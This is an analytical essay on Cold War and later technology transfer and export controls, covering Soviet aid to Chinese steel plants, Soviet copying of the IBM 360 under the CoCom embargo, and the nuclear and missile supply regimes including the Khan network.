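Soviet engineers could learn from samples and documents because they already had factories, laboratories and trained colleagues. China had few of these in 1949. As late as 1957, fewer than 35 per cent of the engineers and technicians in its factories had any education beyond technical middle school. After the two countries signed a treaty of alliance in 1950, the Soviet Union agreed to build copies of whole Soviet factories in China, in a programme known as the 156 Projects, although the final number was 139. *Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development* (Giorcelli and Li, 2026) puts the projects' total value at about $80 billion in 2020 prices, or 45.7 per cent of China's GDP in 1949, although China spread the spending over several years. China paid for all of the Soviet aid, partly with loans from Moscow, and bought the machines at world prices.

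Each factory was supposed to receive training and equipment, including the best Soviet machinery and blueprints. Soviet experts were to spend about three years at a plant, teaching engineers mathematics, physics and chemistry, showing supervisors how to plan production and control quality, and training technicians on the new machines. According to Soviet records, 5,092 technical personnel were in China between 1952 and 1959.

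Almost everything the Soviet Union sent to China arrived late. Soviet factories could not keep up with the orders, and fires, floods and railway accidents destroyed some of the equipment. The Soviet experts had to learn to use machines that were new even in the Soviet Union, and their interpreters needed longer than planned to learn Chinese. Meanwhile, the new Chinese plants started up with old Chinese equipment. Then the alliance broke down over politics and ideology. In July 1960 Moscow suddenly stopped deliveries and withdrew its experts, who took their technical papers with them.

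### What the training was worth

The split left 304 steel plants in three different positions, largely by accident. Three of them, at Baotou, Tangshan and Taiyuan, were meant to copy the same Soviet plant in Volgograd. The furnaces for Baotou and Tangshan left the Soviet Union in 1957, but a fire destroyed Taiyuan's before it could be shipped, and the split came before the Soviets replaced it. Soviet experts reached China in 1958 and trained the workers at Baotou, but Moscow recalled them before they got to Tangshan. An American economist who visited in the early 1960s found systematic quality control at Baotou. At Tangshan he found workers copying Soviet designs without understanding them and producing enormous amounts of scrap.

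Giorcelli and Li followed all 304 plants for about 40 years, using annual reports that the steel industry compiled for the government.

| What the plant had received by the split | Plants | Steel output afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment and training | 98 | 19% above equipment-only plants after 20 years, 49% above after 40 |
| Equipment only | 91 | 12% above plants with neither after 7 years, no significant difference after 20 |
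| Neither | 115 | Mostly flat |

Productivity, meaning output for a given amount of labour, capital and materials, followed much the same course. After 40 years it was 46 per cent higher in the trained plants than in the equipment-only plants.

These comparisons are fair only if the three groups would otherwise have developed alike. In the year before the transfers were due, the plants had similar output, productivity and numbers of engineers. Moscow had promised them equipment of similar value at similar dates, and they were about equally far from coal. Their output had moved in parallel over the previous five years. Beijing would have struggled to steer help towards the most promising plants, because the machines, the experts and even the interpreters' vocabulary were specific to one factory.

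Giorcelli and Li tested whether the government favoured the trained plants after 1960 and found no significant differences in loans, input allocations, production quotas or the turnover of local officials. The famine after the Great Leap Forward and the later programme to build industry inland did not affect one group more than another. The result also holds without Manchuria, where Japanese firms had built steelworks before 1945.

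The data come from internal reports, which managers in a planned economy had reasons to exaggerate, although other firms in the industry checked the reports and customers knew how much steel had arrived. The 304 plants also belonged to only 20 industrial clusters, and neighbours shared local conditions, so the sample contains less independent information than 304 unrelated plants would. The statistical tests allow for this. The grouping also involved some judgement, because the trained group includes nine plants whose experts left after 32 to 35 months of a planned 36.

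The gap kept growing, at first because the trained plants ran the same machines better. Soviet experts had taught them a way of sampling molten iron that cut the time needed to determine its chemical composition from 50 minutes to two, so staff could correct a batch while making it. Trained plants also did more preventive maintenance, had fewer breakdowns and scrapped less steel.

By the late 1960s the Soviet equipment was becoming obsolete, and the trained plants were much more likely to replace it. While China was largely cut off from foreign suppliers, they adopted a newer process that blows oxygen through molten iron, and then machines that cast steel continuously instead of in separate moulds. Plants that had received only equipment were no more likely to adopt either technology than plants that had received nothing. Soviet training had encouraged plants to set up their own research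 laboratories, and some plants ran schools for technicians during the Cultural Revolution, when most advanced education in China had stopped. After China opened to trade in 1978, the trained plants bought less Western equipment to replace what they had and more to complement it. They also exported about a third more steel to the West than equipment-only plants did.

These measurements support both the Defense Science Board panel's view that teaching matters more than equipment and Cohen and Levinthal's view that absorptive capacity is cumulative. Giorcelli and Li count blueprints as part of the equipment, so even the blueprints made little lasting difference.

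### From steel plants to weapons

Giorcelli and Li found a similar pattern across all the industries in the programme, not only steel. In 1985 value added was 41.5 per cent higher at trained firms than at firms that had received only equipment, and between 1998 and 2013 it was 52 per cent higher. They caution that China's command economy limits how far the findings apply elsewhere.

It is also unclear how well the steel study's findings apply to weapons. A lack of training may do more harm in an engine factory than in a steelworks. A steelworks with poorly trained staff still makes steel, as Tangshan did, but a jet engine whose blades stretch too far is dangerous to fly. Yet a government can put its best scientists on one urgent weapon, which it cannot do for 304 steel plants, and it may need only a few working weapons rather than decades of efficient production. For export controls, the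 crucial date is often when a follower first gets a working product. The steel study offers little evidence on this because all the plants were already producing when the Soviet equipment arrived.

The Soviet Union built the Tu-4, its copy of Boeing's B-29, in Kazan without any training from Boeing, so copying a foreign weapon does not always require foreign teachers. They seem to matter most to a country trying to catch up with few experienced engineers of its own, as China was in the 1950s.

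### The Chinese bomb

The Soviet Union also helped China with nuclear technology and missiles. In 1955 it agreed to supply a research reactor, and Chinese physicists trained at Soviet institutes. In October 1957 it secretly promised a sample atomic bomb and its technical documents. It sent R-2 missiles, an improved version of the German V-2, along with drawings and instructors. It designed a uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou and supplied much of the equipment.

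The Soviet Union never delivered the sample bomb. In June 1959 Moscow wrote that it would not provide the bomb or the documents for the time being, citing its talks with the United States and Britain on a nuclear test ban. China gave its bomb project the code number 596, after the year and month of the refusal. The remaining Soviet advisers left in the summer of 1960.

The missile engineers had already learned enough to copy the R-2, and they launched a Chinese-built one in November 1960, within months of the Soviet departure. Their first longer-range missile crashed in March 1962 and did not fly successfully until June 1964. China also drew on the skill of Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist who had trained and taught in California. American officials suspected him of communist sympathies and kept him from leaving for five years, then let him go to China in 1955, where he led the missile programme.

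China tested its first atomic bomb on 16 October 1964. The Soviet refusal cannot have delayed the test by more than the five years and four months between the letter and the test, and probably delayed it by less, because China would have needed some of that time anyway. Lanzhou first produced weapons-grade uranium in January 1964, only nine months before the test, so enrichment was probably the main constraint for much of the period. If so, the departure of the Soviet engineers from Lanzhou delayed China more than Moscow's refusal to supply a sample bomb. But the engineers left most of the plant's equipment behind, and the Chinese staff they had partly trained got the plant running.

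## The Western embargo and Soviet computing, 1949–1994

For most of the Cold War, the United States and its allies ran a joint embargo on technology exports to communist countries, and computers were among the most tightly restricted goods. Soviet engineers built good early computers, fell far behind in the 1960s and then copied an American design. Historians still disagree about how much of the lag the embargo caused.

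### CoCom

The allies used the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which dates from 1949 and met in Paris, to agree on what not to sell. In September 1985 it had fifteen members: the United States, Canada, Japan and twelve European members of NATO. It was not based on a treaty. The members agreed on three lists, covering arms, nuclear items, and industrial goods with military uses, which included computers. Each government wrote the lists into its own law and enforced them.

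The lists allowed exceptions. A government could license sales of the least sensitive goods at its own discretion and tell the other members. It had to submit proposed sales of somewhat more capable goods to the committee, which had promised to consider them favourably. Sales of anything more capable needed the consent of every member. The United States could therefore veto the sale of a British computer to the Soviet Union, but it needed every ally's agreement to add an item to the lists.

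The allies often wanted looser rules than Washington did. Around 1980, West Germany, France and Japan each sold the Soviet Union more advanced technology than the United States did, according to *U.S. sensitive technology export controls toward China* (Levin, Hsu and Cho, 2023), a review of the Soviet precedent for Stanford's Hoover Institution. Washington further annoyed its allies by applying American law to goods that had already left the United States. Neutral countries such as Austria and Sweden were outside the committee, as were India and Singapore.

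### Copying the IBM 360

The first Soviet stored-program digital computer, the MESM, ran in 1951, two years after the first British one and a year after the first American ones. By the mid-1960s the American lead was overwhelming. Goodman (1979), in *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer*, attributes much of this to Soviet leaders seeing computers as machines for scientific calculation. The Soviet Union also had nothing like the American office-equipment firms that sold computers for payrolls and stock records. The Soviet armed forces used the M-20, whose transistor version appeared only in late 1964. Soviet factories built perhaps 3,000 machines of both versions over about 15 years, while IBM built more than 14,000 of its transistorised 1400 series between 1960 and 1963. Goodman thinks the Soviet military could have had better machines sooner if it had pressed for them.

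In 1964 IBM announced the System/360, a family of computers of different sizes that could run the same programs. A customer who outgrew one model could move to a larger one without rewriting its programs. By 1970 IBM had built more than 35,000 of these computers. The Soviet attempt at such a family, the Ural-10 series, was difficult to program, and Goodman doubts that its factory made more than 1,000.

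Sources disagree about when Moscow decided to copy IBM. Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3*, reports that a senior official of the Soviet Academy of Sciences had leaked the decision to the journal about ten years earlier, whereas the official history dates it to December 1969. In the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part I)*, the engineer who ran the pilot project describes several steps. In January 1967 a commission called for copying a foreign design exactly, so that Soviet users could run the programs already written for it. The pilot design followed IBM and was ready that summer. The government kept exploring licences from the British firm ICL and from Siemens in West Germany until late 1969, but the foreign currency did not come through in time. IBM's documentation was also much easier to get,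 and Soviet bookshops sold some of its manuals in translation.

The engineers copied the IBM machines' architecture, meaning the set of instructions the machines could carry out and the way they exchanged data with disks and printers. They worked out the circuits and manufacturing methods themselves, whereas Tupolev's bureau had tried to reproduce the B-29 part by part. A program is a long list of instructions, so a Soviet machine with the same architecture could run IBM's programs even if its circuits were different. This would give Soviet users access to software that had cost IBM and its customers several billion dollars.

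The Soviet Union persuaded its reluctant allies to share the work in a programme called Ryad, Russian for "row". Soviet plants developed the largest models and East Germany developed a medium-sized one. Poland specialised in printers and Bulgaria in disk units. Hungary adapted a small French computer and Czechoslovakia modified a design of its own, but neither machine was very compatible with the rest.

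Soviet planners had hoped to start series production of Ryad computers in 1970. The CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computer Program* (August 1973) estimated that the programme was at least three years behind schedule. It also estimated that planners had counted on making 3,000 to 5,000 machines a year by 1975 and would probably get a few hundred. It attributed these problems to shortages of good components, outdated production methods and, above all, the lack of any single authority to coordinate the institutes and ministries involved. Users also had reason to hesitate, because one medium-sized Ryad cost about 900,000 roubles, nearly three times as much as the older Soviet machine that many already knew.

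The copies were old designs by the time they appeared. The first Ryads were in production by 1973, about eight years after the 360. IBM introduced its next family, the System/370, in 1970, and Goodman expected the Soviet equivalent to enter production between 1979 and 1982, a lag of nine to twelve years. Copying made some lag unavoidable, because a cautious copier waits until a design is proven and then needs time to reproduce it. Adapting the 360 took the Soviet bloc as long as IBM had needed to develop it. The CIA had also predicted that Soviet industry would tend to freeze the design once production was running, because its factories were slow to accept modifications.

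Soviet users were still better off than before. For the first time they could generally get disk storage and printers that handled Cyrillic text, and several thousand Ryads were in operation by 1979.

### The Military Industrial Commission's shopping lists

In 1981 a KGB officer whom the French code-named Farewell gave the West detailed papers on how the Soviet Union acquired foreign technology. American intelligence agencies drew on them for the Department of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985). The estimate mentioned earlier, of how much time Western technology could save Soviet weapons research, comes from this assessment.

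The system worked through the Military Industrial Commission, which supervised all Soviet weapons development. Design bureaus in twelve industries asked for particular Western machines or documents. The commission compiled these requests into lists and assigned each item a budget and a collector, usually the KGB, military intelligence or an East European service. In the mid-1970s, for example, the radio ministry wanted technical documents on three IBM 370 models and their operating system, and the commission gave the job to the KGB. Another request was for an American machine that tested memory chips. Soviet engineers got one and copied its design, saving several hundred man-years of work.

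Each year collectors brought home 6,000 to 10,000 pieces of equipment and about 100,000 documents, and some 90 per cent of the documents were unclassified. In the early 1980s this material helped more than 5,000 military research projects a year. It let staff skip or shorten a stage of research in 27 per cent of these projects and raised the technical level in 66 per cent. The remaining 7 per cent or so were new or redirected projects, which the American analysts considered the most significant.

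The percentages count projects and do not measure how much each one gained. A design bureau in the 66 per cent might have acquired the basis for a new radar or just one useful test procedure. There is also no comparison group, because the total includes virtually every Soviet military research project. The figures came from Soviet ministries assessing their own success, and officials had reason to please their superiors. The ministries' estimates of money saved probably left out capital costs, which would understate the savings. The American analysts noted that the Soviet Union still took about as long as before to field an advanced weapon, so the main gain may have been better weapons rather than earlier ones.

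It is even harder to learn from these papers what the embargo prevented. Collectors met about a third of the requests each year, in whole or in part. The US Department of Defense took the unmet requests as a sign that export controls, counterintelligence and company security were having some effect, though requests can go unmet for many reasons, including a collector's incompetence. The National Academies' *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem*, a chapter of a 1987 study by American scientific advisers, reports that around 70 per cent of what the Soviets did acquire was under export control. The advisers judged espionage the most valuable channel and pointed out that export controls do little to stop it.

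Alongside the one-off requests, the Soviet Union bought production equipment in bulk, often through diversion. Richard Mueller, a West German trader, at one time had more than 75 firms for diverting goods. In 1983 he tried to send Moscow seven American VAX computers, which were useful for designing chips. Swedish and West German authorities seized much of the shipment, but some got through.

### Toshiba and Kongsberg

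The best-known diversion involved machine tools. In 1982 and 1983 Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Toshiba, shipped four large milling machines to a shipyard in Leningrad. Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the computer controls. The machines could cut the complicated curves of a ship's propeller, and CoCom's rules forbade selling anything that capable. The Japanese exporters obtained permission by describing a simpler model. CoCom learned of the sale only in late 1985, from a former employee of a trading company that had worked on the deal, and the Japanese government at first accepted Toshiba Machine's denials.

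American officials said that smoother propellers were making Soviet submarines quieter and much harder to track. It is doubtful how much the four machines contributed, because Soviet submarines had started getting quieter before the machines arrived, and John Walker, a spy in the US Navy, had been selling secrets to Moscow since the late 1960s.

The political consequences are clearer. Toshiba's chairman and president resigned in July 1987. Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to the communist bloc for a year and increased the penalties in its export law. In 1988 Congress banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company for three years, and barred both parent companies from federal contracts for the same period. The machines stayed in Leningrad, but the penalties gave other firms good reason to check their customers.

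The National Academies panel thought that losing a few units of most products would seldom matter much militarily, because making copies depends on the factory's capabilities. It made an exception for what the Defense Science Board had called keystone equipment, where a few pieces can help a factory produce other hardware in quantity. The propeller machines were arguably keystone equipment.

### What caused the lag

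Cappiello (2010), in *Minding the Gap*, argues that the embargo and the Soviet response to it together widened the gap between Soviet and Western computing. In 1967, under pressure from its allies, Washington relaxed its policy to allow licences for low-performance computer production lines in Eastern Europe. Within months the Soviet government decided to import foreign computers and technology, and moved resources away from its own computer research. This left it dependent on suppliers who could still refuse to sell it their best technology. Mikhail Sulim, the official who had launched the Ryad project, later said that "of the two possible paths of development, we chose the wrong one".

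Soviet computer scientists had been asking for a family of compatible computers since at least 1959, and if Holland's source was right, the decision to follow IBM came years before the American relaxation. Despite the suggestive timing, IBM's success and the appeal of its software seem enough to explain the choice. The abandoned path may not have worked out better. The engineer who ran the pilot project still considered the choice of IBM reasonable, given how far its European competitors later fell behind.

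Levin and colleagues find no substantial evidence that American controls had a significant effect, and attribute the Soviet lag mainly to the country's institutions. The United States relaxed its controls in 1969 and tightened them about ten years later, but the lag persisted throughout. They argue that the planned economy could not turn foreign products into its own innovations because it was short of the trained people, managers and supporting industries that a modern computer centre needs.

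The controls were only partly relaxed, so this period does not show what the Soviet computer industry could have done without an embargo. In the early 1970s the American government still refused to let a firm sell the Soviet Union two plants for making magnetic tape and disk packs, worth nearly $50 million. Later in the decade it blocked the sale of an advanced $13 million computer, as Time magazine reported.

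A better test is to look at each technology separately, as Goodman's *The Impact of U.S. Export Controls on the Soviet Computer Industry* does for the five in the table. The details here come from Goodman's 1979 article and the CIA's 1973 study.

| Technology | What the embargo could do | What else held the Soviets back |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Very little, since IBM had thousands of customers and much of the documentation was public | Too little memory on most machines, too few trained people |
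| Chips | Hindered purchases of equipment and kept out complete factories, though many machines got through | Poor testing and quality control, competing military demand |
| Magnetic disks | Blocked an American disk-pack plant, but some equipment came from Japan and France | Years of slow development |
| Core memory, the main working memory of the time | Moscow was still trying to buy highly automated plants in 1973 | Output about a third of what 3,000 small Ryads a year would need |
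| Large scientific computers | Washington could refuse individual sales | Slow memory and unreliable disks and printers, even on the best Soviet model |

Software is the most informative case because the West could hardly stop the Soviet bloc from getting IBM's programs. Goodman thought a serious attempt would have hurt the United States more. The Soviet Union still used software badly. Its computer factories earned their bonuses mainly for the number of processors they built, so they had little reason to help customers, who often had to write their own programs and maintain their own machines. Soviet institutions could evidently cause a long lag even where the embargo had little effect.

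The evidence on chips, by contrast, suggests that the embargo did hold Soviet computing back. The CIA estimated that building 3,000 small Ryad computers a year would take 50 to 60 million integrated circuits, while all Soviet industry made 30 to 40 million in 1972. Chips were therefore scarce, and the embargo made the equipment for producing them harder to buy. According to the US Department of Defense, the Soviets later acquired more than 2,500 major pieces of Western chipmaking equipment, which helped them cut the Western lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in 1985. If that is right, lack of equipment was a serious constraint and a tighter embargo would have prolonged the lag, though the department was arguing for tighter controls.

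Other estimates are less favorable to Soviet industry. The National Academies panel, which had reviewed the intelligence, put the Soviet Union five to ten years behind in most technologies with both civil and military uses, and did not think it was catching up. Wellman (1989), in *A Chip in the Curtain*, cites estimates from 1985 of a 10 to 15 year gap in computer technology. These figures cover different things, so they do not strictly contradict each other. A country can learn to make a fairly recent chip in small numbers and still be far behind in the computers that ordinary factories and offices use. Soviet engineers copied one Intel microprocessor and kept the equivalent of its American part number, but the American analysts expected such copying to become much slower as chips grew more complex.

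The National Academies panel partly supports both sides. It agreed with the institutional explanation, describing laboratories so secretive and isolated that they repeated each other's work, and managers who avoided new methods for fear of missing their quotas. It thought more Western technology was unlikely to narrow the gap much while the West kept innovating quickly. But it also raised the possibility, close to Cappiello's argument, that dependence on outdated Western equipment had prolonged or even widened the Soviet lag, particularly in computer science.

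Eastern Europe also had planned economies and was under the embargo, yet Goodman thought that some of its countries might have had more computing capability per head than the Soviet Union, and gave greater contact with Western specialists as one likely reason. Moscow limited such contact by restricting its own people's travel. The comparison is imperfect, since Washington had approved some sales of IBM 360s to Eastern Europe, but it suggests that the Soviet Union caused part of its own isolation.

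Soviet institutions would probably have left the country years behind even without the embargo, which seems to have added to the delay mainly where production depended on specialised equipment, as with chips and perhaps disks. None of these studies estimates how many years the embargo added.

The lag mainly hurt users the embargo was not aimed at. In *Soviet Computer Technology*, the CIA judged that the Soviets had enough computers for high-priority military and civilian projects that needed only small numbers. Shortages and delays would affect everyone else, including the allies. It is hard to disarm a government by making computers scarce when it can give its missile designers the first machines produced.

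By the late 1980s the embargo was also becoming harder to maintain. According to a press report, *U.S. Shift Urged On Export Rules For Technology*, a National Research Council committee under Goodman found in 1988 that controls had kept some technologies out of communist countries but were putting American manufacturers at a growing disadvantage. A later National Academies panel agreed with the committee that many computer products had become cheap commodities, with many producers and close substitutes. CoCom's members dissolved it in March 1994, after the Soviet Union collapsed. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, includes Russia, and no member can veto another's exports.

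## Nuclear and missile programmes under supply controls, 1970–2015

CoCom was aimed mainly at the Soviet Union. From the 1970s the leading suppliers, including the Soviet Union itself, also tried to keep nuclear weapons and long-range missiles from states that did not yet have them. Most of these states were poorer than the Soviet Union and relied more on foreign purchases. Few of them acquired nuclear weapons, but how much the controls contributed to this is disputed.

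The hardest part of building a nuclear bomb is usually getting the explosive material, either plutonium or highly enriched uranium. States extract plutonium from used reactor fuel by "reprocessing". To make highly enriched uranium, most recent programmes have tried to use gas centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that separate out the form of uranium that weapons need. Both processes overlap with civilian nuclear power, so suppliers could not simply ban the trade.

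### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device built with the help of Canadian and American technology. Canada had supplied a reactor without safeguards, which are inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to check that nuclear material stays in civilian use. Seven supplier governments began meeting at Washington's invitation to prevent a repeat, and in 1978 a larger group published common guidelines. The guidelines include a "trigger list" of items specially designed for nuclear use, such as reactors and enrichment plants. A buyer of a listed item has to accept safeguards on it and promise not to use it for explosives. The suppliers also agreed to show restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology.

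Stewart (2025), in *Finally a functional regime*, uses British archives to argue that the Nuclear Suppliers Group was incomplete. France would not make sales conditional on safeguards at every one of a buyer's nuclear sites. The group also had no rules for dual-use goods, which have both industrial and nuclear uses. The full group did not meet between September 1977 and March 1991.

Pakistan took advantage of this gap. In 1976 British officials learned that Pakistan might be trying to buy a common type of electrical equipment, and concluded that it was working on centrifuges. The Department of Trade worried about how controls would affect other exports, and Britain did not decide to control the equipment until October 1978. It then had to approach other governments individually, starting with five whose firms made the equipment and six whose firms might make it. Pakistan had working centrifuges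 by 1978. A functioning committee could probably have acted sooner, though the archives do not show how long Pakistan would then have needed.

Refusing to sell a whole plant worked better. Under American pressure, France told Pakistan in March 1977 that it was cancelling the sale of a reprocessing plant. Pakistan instead concentrated on enrichment, which it could pursue by buying parts.

The suppliers closed most of these gaps in 1992, after inspectors had uncovered a large secret programme in Iraq. They adopted a dual-use list and required safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear activities as a condition of supply. They also began telling each other which licences they had refused, so that a rejected buyer could not turn to another country. In 2004 they added a catch-all clause. The Nuclear Suppliers Group now has 48 participating governments, which agree the rules by consensus but decide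 on licences individually.

### The missile regime's record

The payload and range limits in the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) reflect its original concern with nuclear weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance*, the regime's founders assumed that a first-generation nuclear warhead would weigh at least 500 kilograms and that a strategic strike would need a range of at least 300 kilometres. Since 1993 the regime has also covered missiles meant for chemical or biological weapons. These weapons can be lighter, so officials have to judge a buyer's intentions as well as the missile's size. The MTCR guidelines say the regime is not meant to impede space programmes, but this is difficult because a satellite launcher uses almost the same technology as a ballistic missile.

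The regime has no penalties of its own, but American law imposes sanctions on firms and governments that sell controlled items to certain countries. The regime began with 7 members and expanded, but it has added few since the early 2000s (SIPRI 2022).

Argentina, Egypt and Iraq abandoned a joint missile, the Condor II, and Brazil, South Africa, South Korea and Taiwan shelved or ended missile or space-launcher programmes. The Arms Control Association reports that the Missile Technology Control Regime, formed in 1987, often gets credit for slowing or stopping such programmes. Some of that credit may belong to the United States. South Korea, which depended on American protection, had already agreed to limit the range of its missiles in 1979. Iran, India, North Korea and Pakistan continued their programmes, and all four have deployed missiles that can fly more than 1,000 kilometres.

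### The Khan network and its customers

A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands in the early 1970s on centrifuges for Urenco, a European enrichment company. He passed Urenco designs to Pakistan in 1974 and went home the next year to run its enrichment programme. He then bought what he needed through Urenco's suppliers and through front companies abroad. In a 1999 newspaper interview that Albright (2001) quotes in *Preventing Illegal Exports*, Khan said the front companies charged commissions of 15 to 25 per cent. That is about what smugglers charged in 1824 to get British textile machines into France.

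Khan later used this purchasing network to sell centrifuges, parts, drawings and advice. Its customers included Iran, Libya and North Korea.

Libya bought the most for the least result. The Los Angeles Times (2008), citing an IAEA investigation, reported that Khan first offered it centrifuges in 1984, but the Libyans decided they had neither the people nor the money. They made a deal in 1991, and a United Nations embargo the next year left the equipment stuck in a Dubai warehouse. By 1997 Libya nevertheless had 20 assembled centrifuges and parts for 200 more, and in 2002 it began receiving an order for about 10,000 centrifuges of a more advanced type. It also had bomb drawings from Khan. A Swiss family in the network gave it technical data and training, according to *A Case Study of Illicit Transfer*, an account of the family's prosecution. Yet the IAEA concluded that Libya never put uranium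 into the machines. When inspectors came to remove the equipment, much was still in its packing crates.

The other countries had more people who could work with what they acquired.

| Country | What it acquired | What its own engineers did | Position by 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | Urenco drawings, parts from Western firms | Had working centrifuges by 1978 and a finished design after about six years | Nuclear weapons |
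| Iran | Khan's drawings and used parts | Built an enrichment industry, but first tested a centrifuge of a new design only in 2009 | About 19,000 centrifuges in 2014, no bomb |
| North Korea | The better of Khan's designs | Made the parts itself, probably by 2009 | Nuclear weapons |
| Libya | Centrifuges, parts, bomb drawings, training | Made almost no progress | Gave up the programme in 2003 |

Montgomery (2025), in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, argues that Khan's help slowed the programmes that received it. Urenco had already abandoned the design that Khan took, and the drawings were incomplete and did not explain the designers' choices. Pakistan dropped plans for a simpler machine to use them. It needed six years, while countries that developed simple centrifuges themselves needed an average of two. North Korea's first nuclear test, in 2006, used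 plutonium, so Khan's centrifuges did not speed it up.

Montgomery goes further and calls the spread of centrifuges a success for nonproliferation. This seems too strong, because Pakistan did get the bomb and centrifuges probably enlarged North Korea's arsenal. The comparison between six years and two is also rough, because Pakistan was attempting a more ambitious machine from a weaker industrial base. Pakistan may well have chosen badly, but it does not follow that Iran or North Korea would have done better with no help.

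### From Soviet Scuds to North Korean exports

Short-range missiles spread further than centrifuges. The Soviet Union sold its Scud-B, a missile of the early 1960s with a range of about 300 kilometres, to many allies, including Egypt. By most accounts Egypt passed a few to North Korea between the mid-1970s and about 1980. North Korean engineers took them apart, and in 1984 North Korea tested its own version. Iran, then at war with Iraq and short of missiles, helped pay for North Korean production. It received about 100 Scuds in 1987 and 1988, and later help setting up its own assembly lines.

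North Korea next extended the design's range to about 500 kilometres, then scaled it up into the Nodong, which can fly more than 1,000 kilometres. It tested the Nodong in 1993. In 1998 Pakistan flew the Ghauri and Iran flew the Shahab-3, both closely related to the Nodong. Iran's own engineers then modified the design, and Scud-family missiles later reached armed groups.

It is uncertain how much of this was copying. Markus Schiller, a German missile engineer, argued in a 2012 RAND report that North Korea had tested its missiles too rarely to have developed them alone, and probably had considerable Soviet or Russian help. In 1992, Russian security services stopped dozens of missile specialists at a Moscow airport as they were leaving for North Korea. If Schiller is right, North Korea's Scud lineage owes less to learning from samples than to teaching, which Giorcelli and Li found so valuable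 in Chinese steel plants.

The missile regime did little to restrain this trade. The original Soviet sales came before it, and Egypt, North Korea, Iran and Pakistan never joined. Ellis (2001), in *Beyond Nonproliferation*, calls such trade "secondary proliferation" and finds that the usual controls largely fail to affect it, although they may sometimes slow it or raise its cost. Daniel Salisbury points out that North Korea's missiles continued to improve even under a United Nations embargo on missile technology.

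### Kemp's case against relying on controls

Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that nearly any state can now build a basic 1960s-type centrifuge without foreign help or controlled imports. The study covers the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and draws on once-secret American and British government studies. Kemp told MIT News' *3 Questions* that his team also interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. He concluded that technology had once been a real barrier, but that the barrier faded in the 1970s and 1980s as ordinary manufacturing became good enough to make the same basic machine.

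Thirteen of the twenty countries in Kemp's study built enrichment facilities without outside help, according to *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, a summary by Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) instead reports that fourteen countries in the study acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources. A small centrifuge plant is also hard to detect from a distance. Kemp therefore wants governments to focus more on why states seek the bomb.

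He does not want to abolish controls. They still make advanced centrifuges harder to build, hinder other routes to the bomb and add to the troubles of badly organised states such as Libya. They also force a state to develop its own machines and spend time fixing their faults.

Kemp's history is strong evidence that a ban on exporting centrifuge parts cannot stop a competent country from building centrifuges. It is weaker evidence about the countries that worry governments most, because the countries that succeeded alone included Italy and Sweden, which had advanced engineering industries and never built a bomb. A country with a working centrifuge also has much more to do before it has a weapon.

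### Skill and management

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) examines the skills needed for the weapon itself. MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed American weapons designers, who said their work depended heavily on judgement acquired over years alongside experienced colleagues. The early British and Soviet projects had information from others but still had to work out a great deal for themselves. MacKenzie and Spinardi suggested that if designers stopped practising and training successors, the world could partly "uninvent" nuclear weapons. Their interviews are better evidence about refined designs than about a crude first bomb, which may need much less of this skill.

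The record of whole bomb projects supports the view that they remain hard. In *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, Hymans (2013) counts seventeen projects in which top leaders gave a clear order to build a bomb.

| Start of project | Projects | Succeeded | Average time to success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1970 | 7 | 7 | About 7 years |
| From 1970 | 10 | 3 | About 17 years |

Later projects were not faster than early ones, even though much of the science was public and more equipment was for sale, which suggests that technical difficulty was not the main obstacle. Hymans blames management. Scientists largely controlled their own work in the early projects, but many later ones were controlled by rulers who could overrule experts, promoted flatterers and looked for shortcuts abroad. Lack of money does not explain the failures, because the countries that failed were on average richer at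 the start than those that succeeded.

Hymans's main example is Iraq, which could buy a great deal in the 1980s. In 1987 it gave H&H Metalform, a German firm of seven people, a machine-tool contract worth about 27 times the firm's 1984 sales, and took a half share in the firm. In 1989, according to Albright, it sent 22 of its centrifuge staff on a course at a German company that worked for Urenco. Yet after nearly a decade and about a billion dollars, Iraq had made no highly enriched uranium. The IAEA later estimated that, left alone, Iraq might have had enough for a bomb in 1994 at the earliest, which Hymans considers too generous. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who interviewed Iraqi scientists, disagrees with him, writing in the Wilson Center's *Giving Up on the Bomb* that the 1991 war interrupted Iraq when it was close to a breakthrough, while Libya's programme was failing.

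Hymans gives export controls little credit because they were weak until the early 1990s, when the slowdown was already well under way. But suppliers also faced pressure outside the formal rules. Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, argues that the superpowers increasingly worked together from the mid-1970s to restrain sellers who had been competing for customers. The cancelled French plant fits this account. Seven states acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1974, two between 1975 and 1990, and one after that. Ten cases are too few to tell whether the slowdown came from better cooperation among suppliers or worse management among buyers, and both may have contributed.

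Kemp and Hymans disagree less than they appear to, because Kemp asks whether a country can build one kind of machine and Hymans asks whether a government can complete a weapons project. Kemp agrees that knowing how to run a research programme is still a barrier. Most countries that could build a bomb have chosen not to. Montgomery notes that Japan, Sweden, Switzerland, Australia and West Germany only explored the idea, apparently because they had no strong reason to go further.

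### Statistical studies of nuclear assistance

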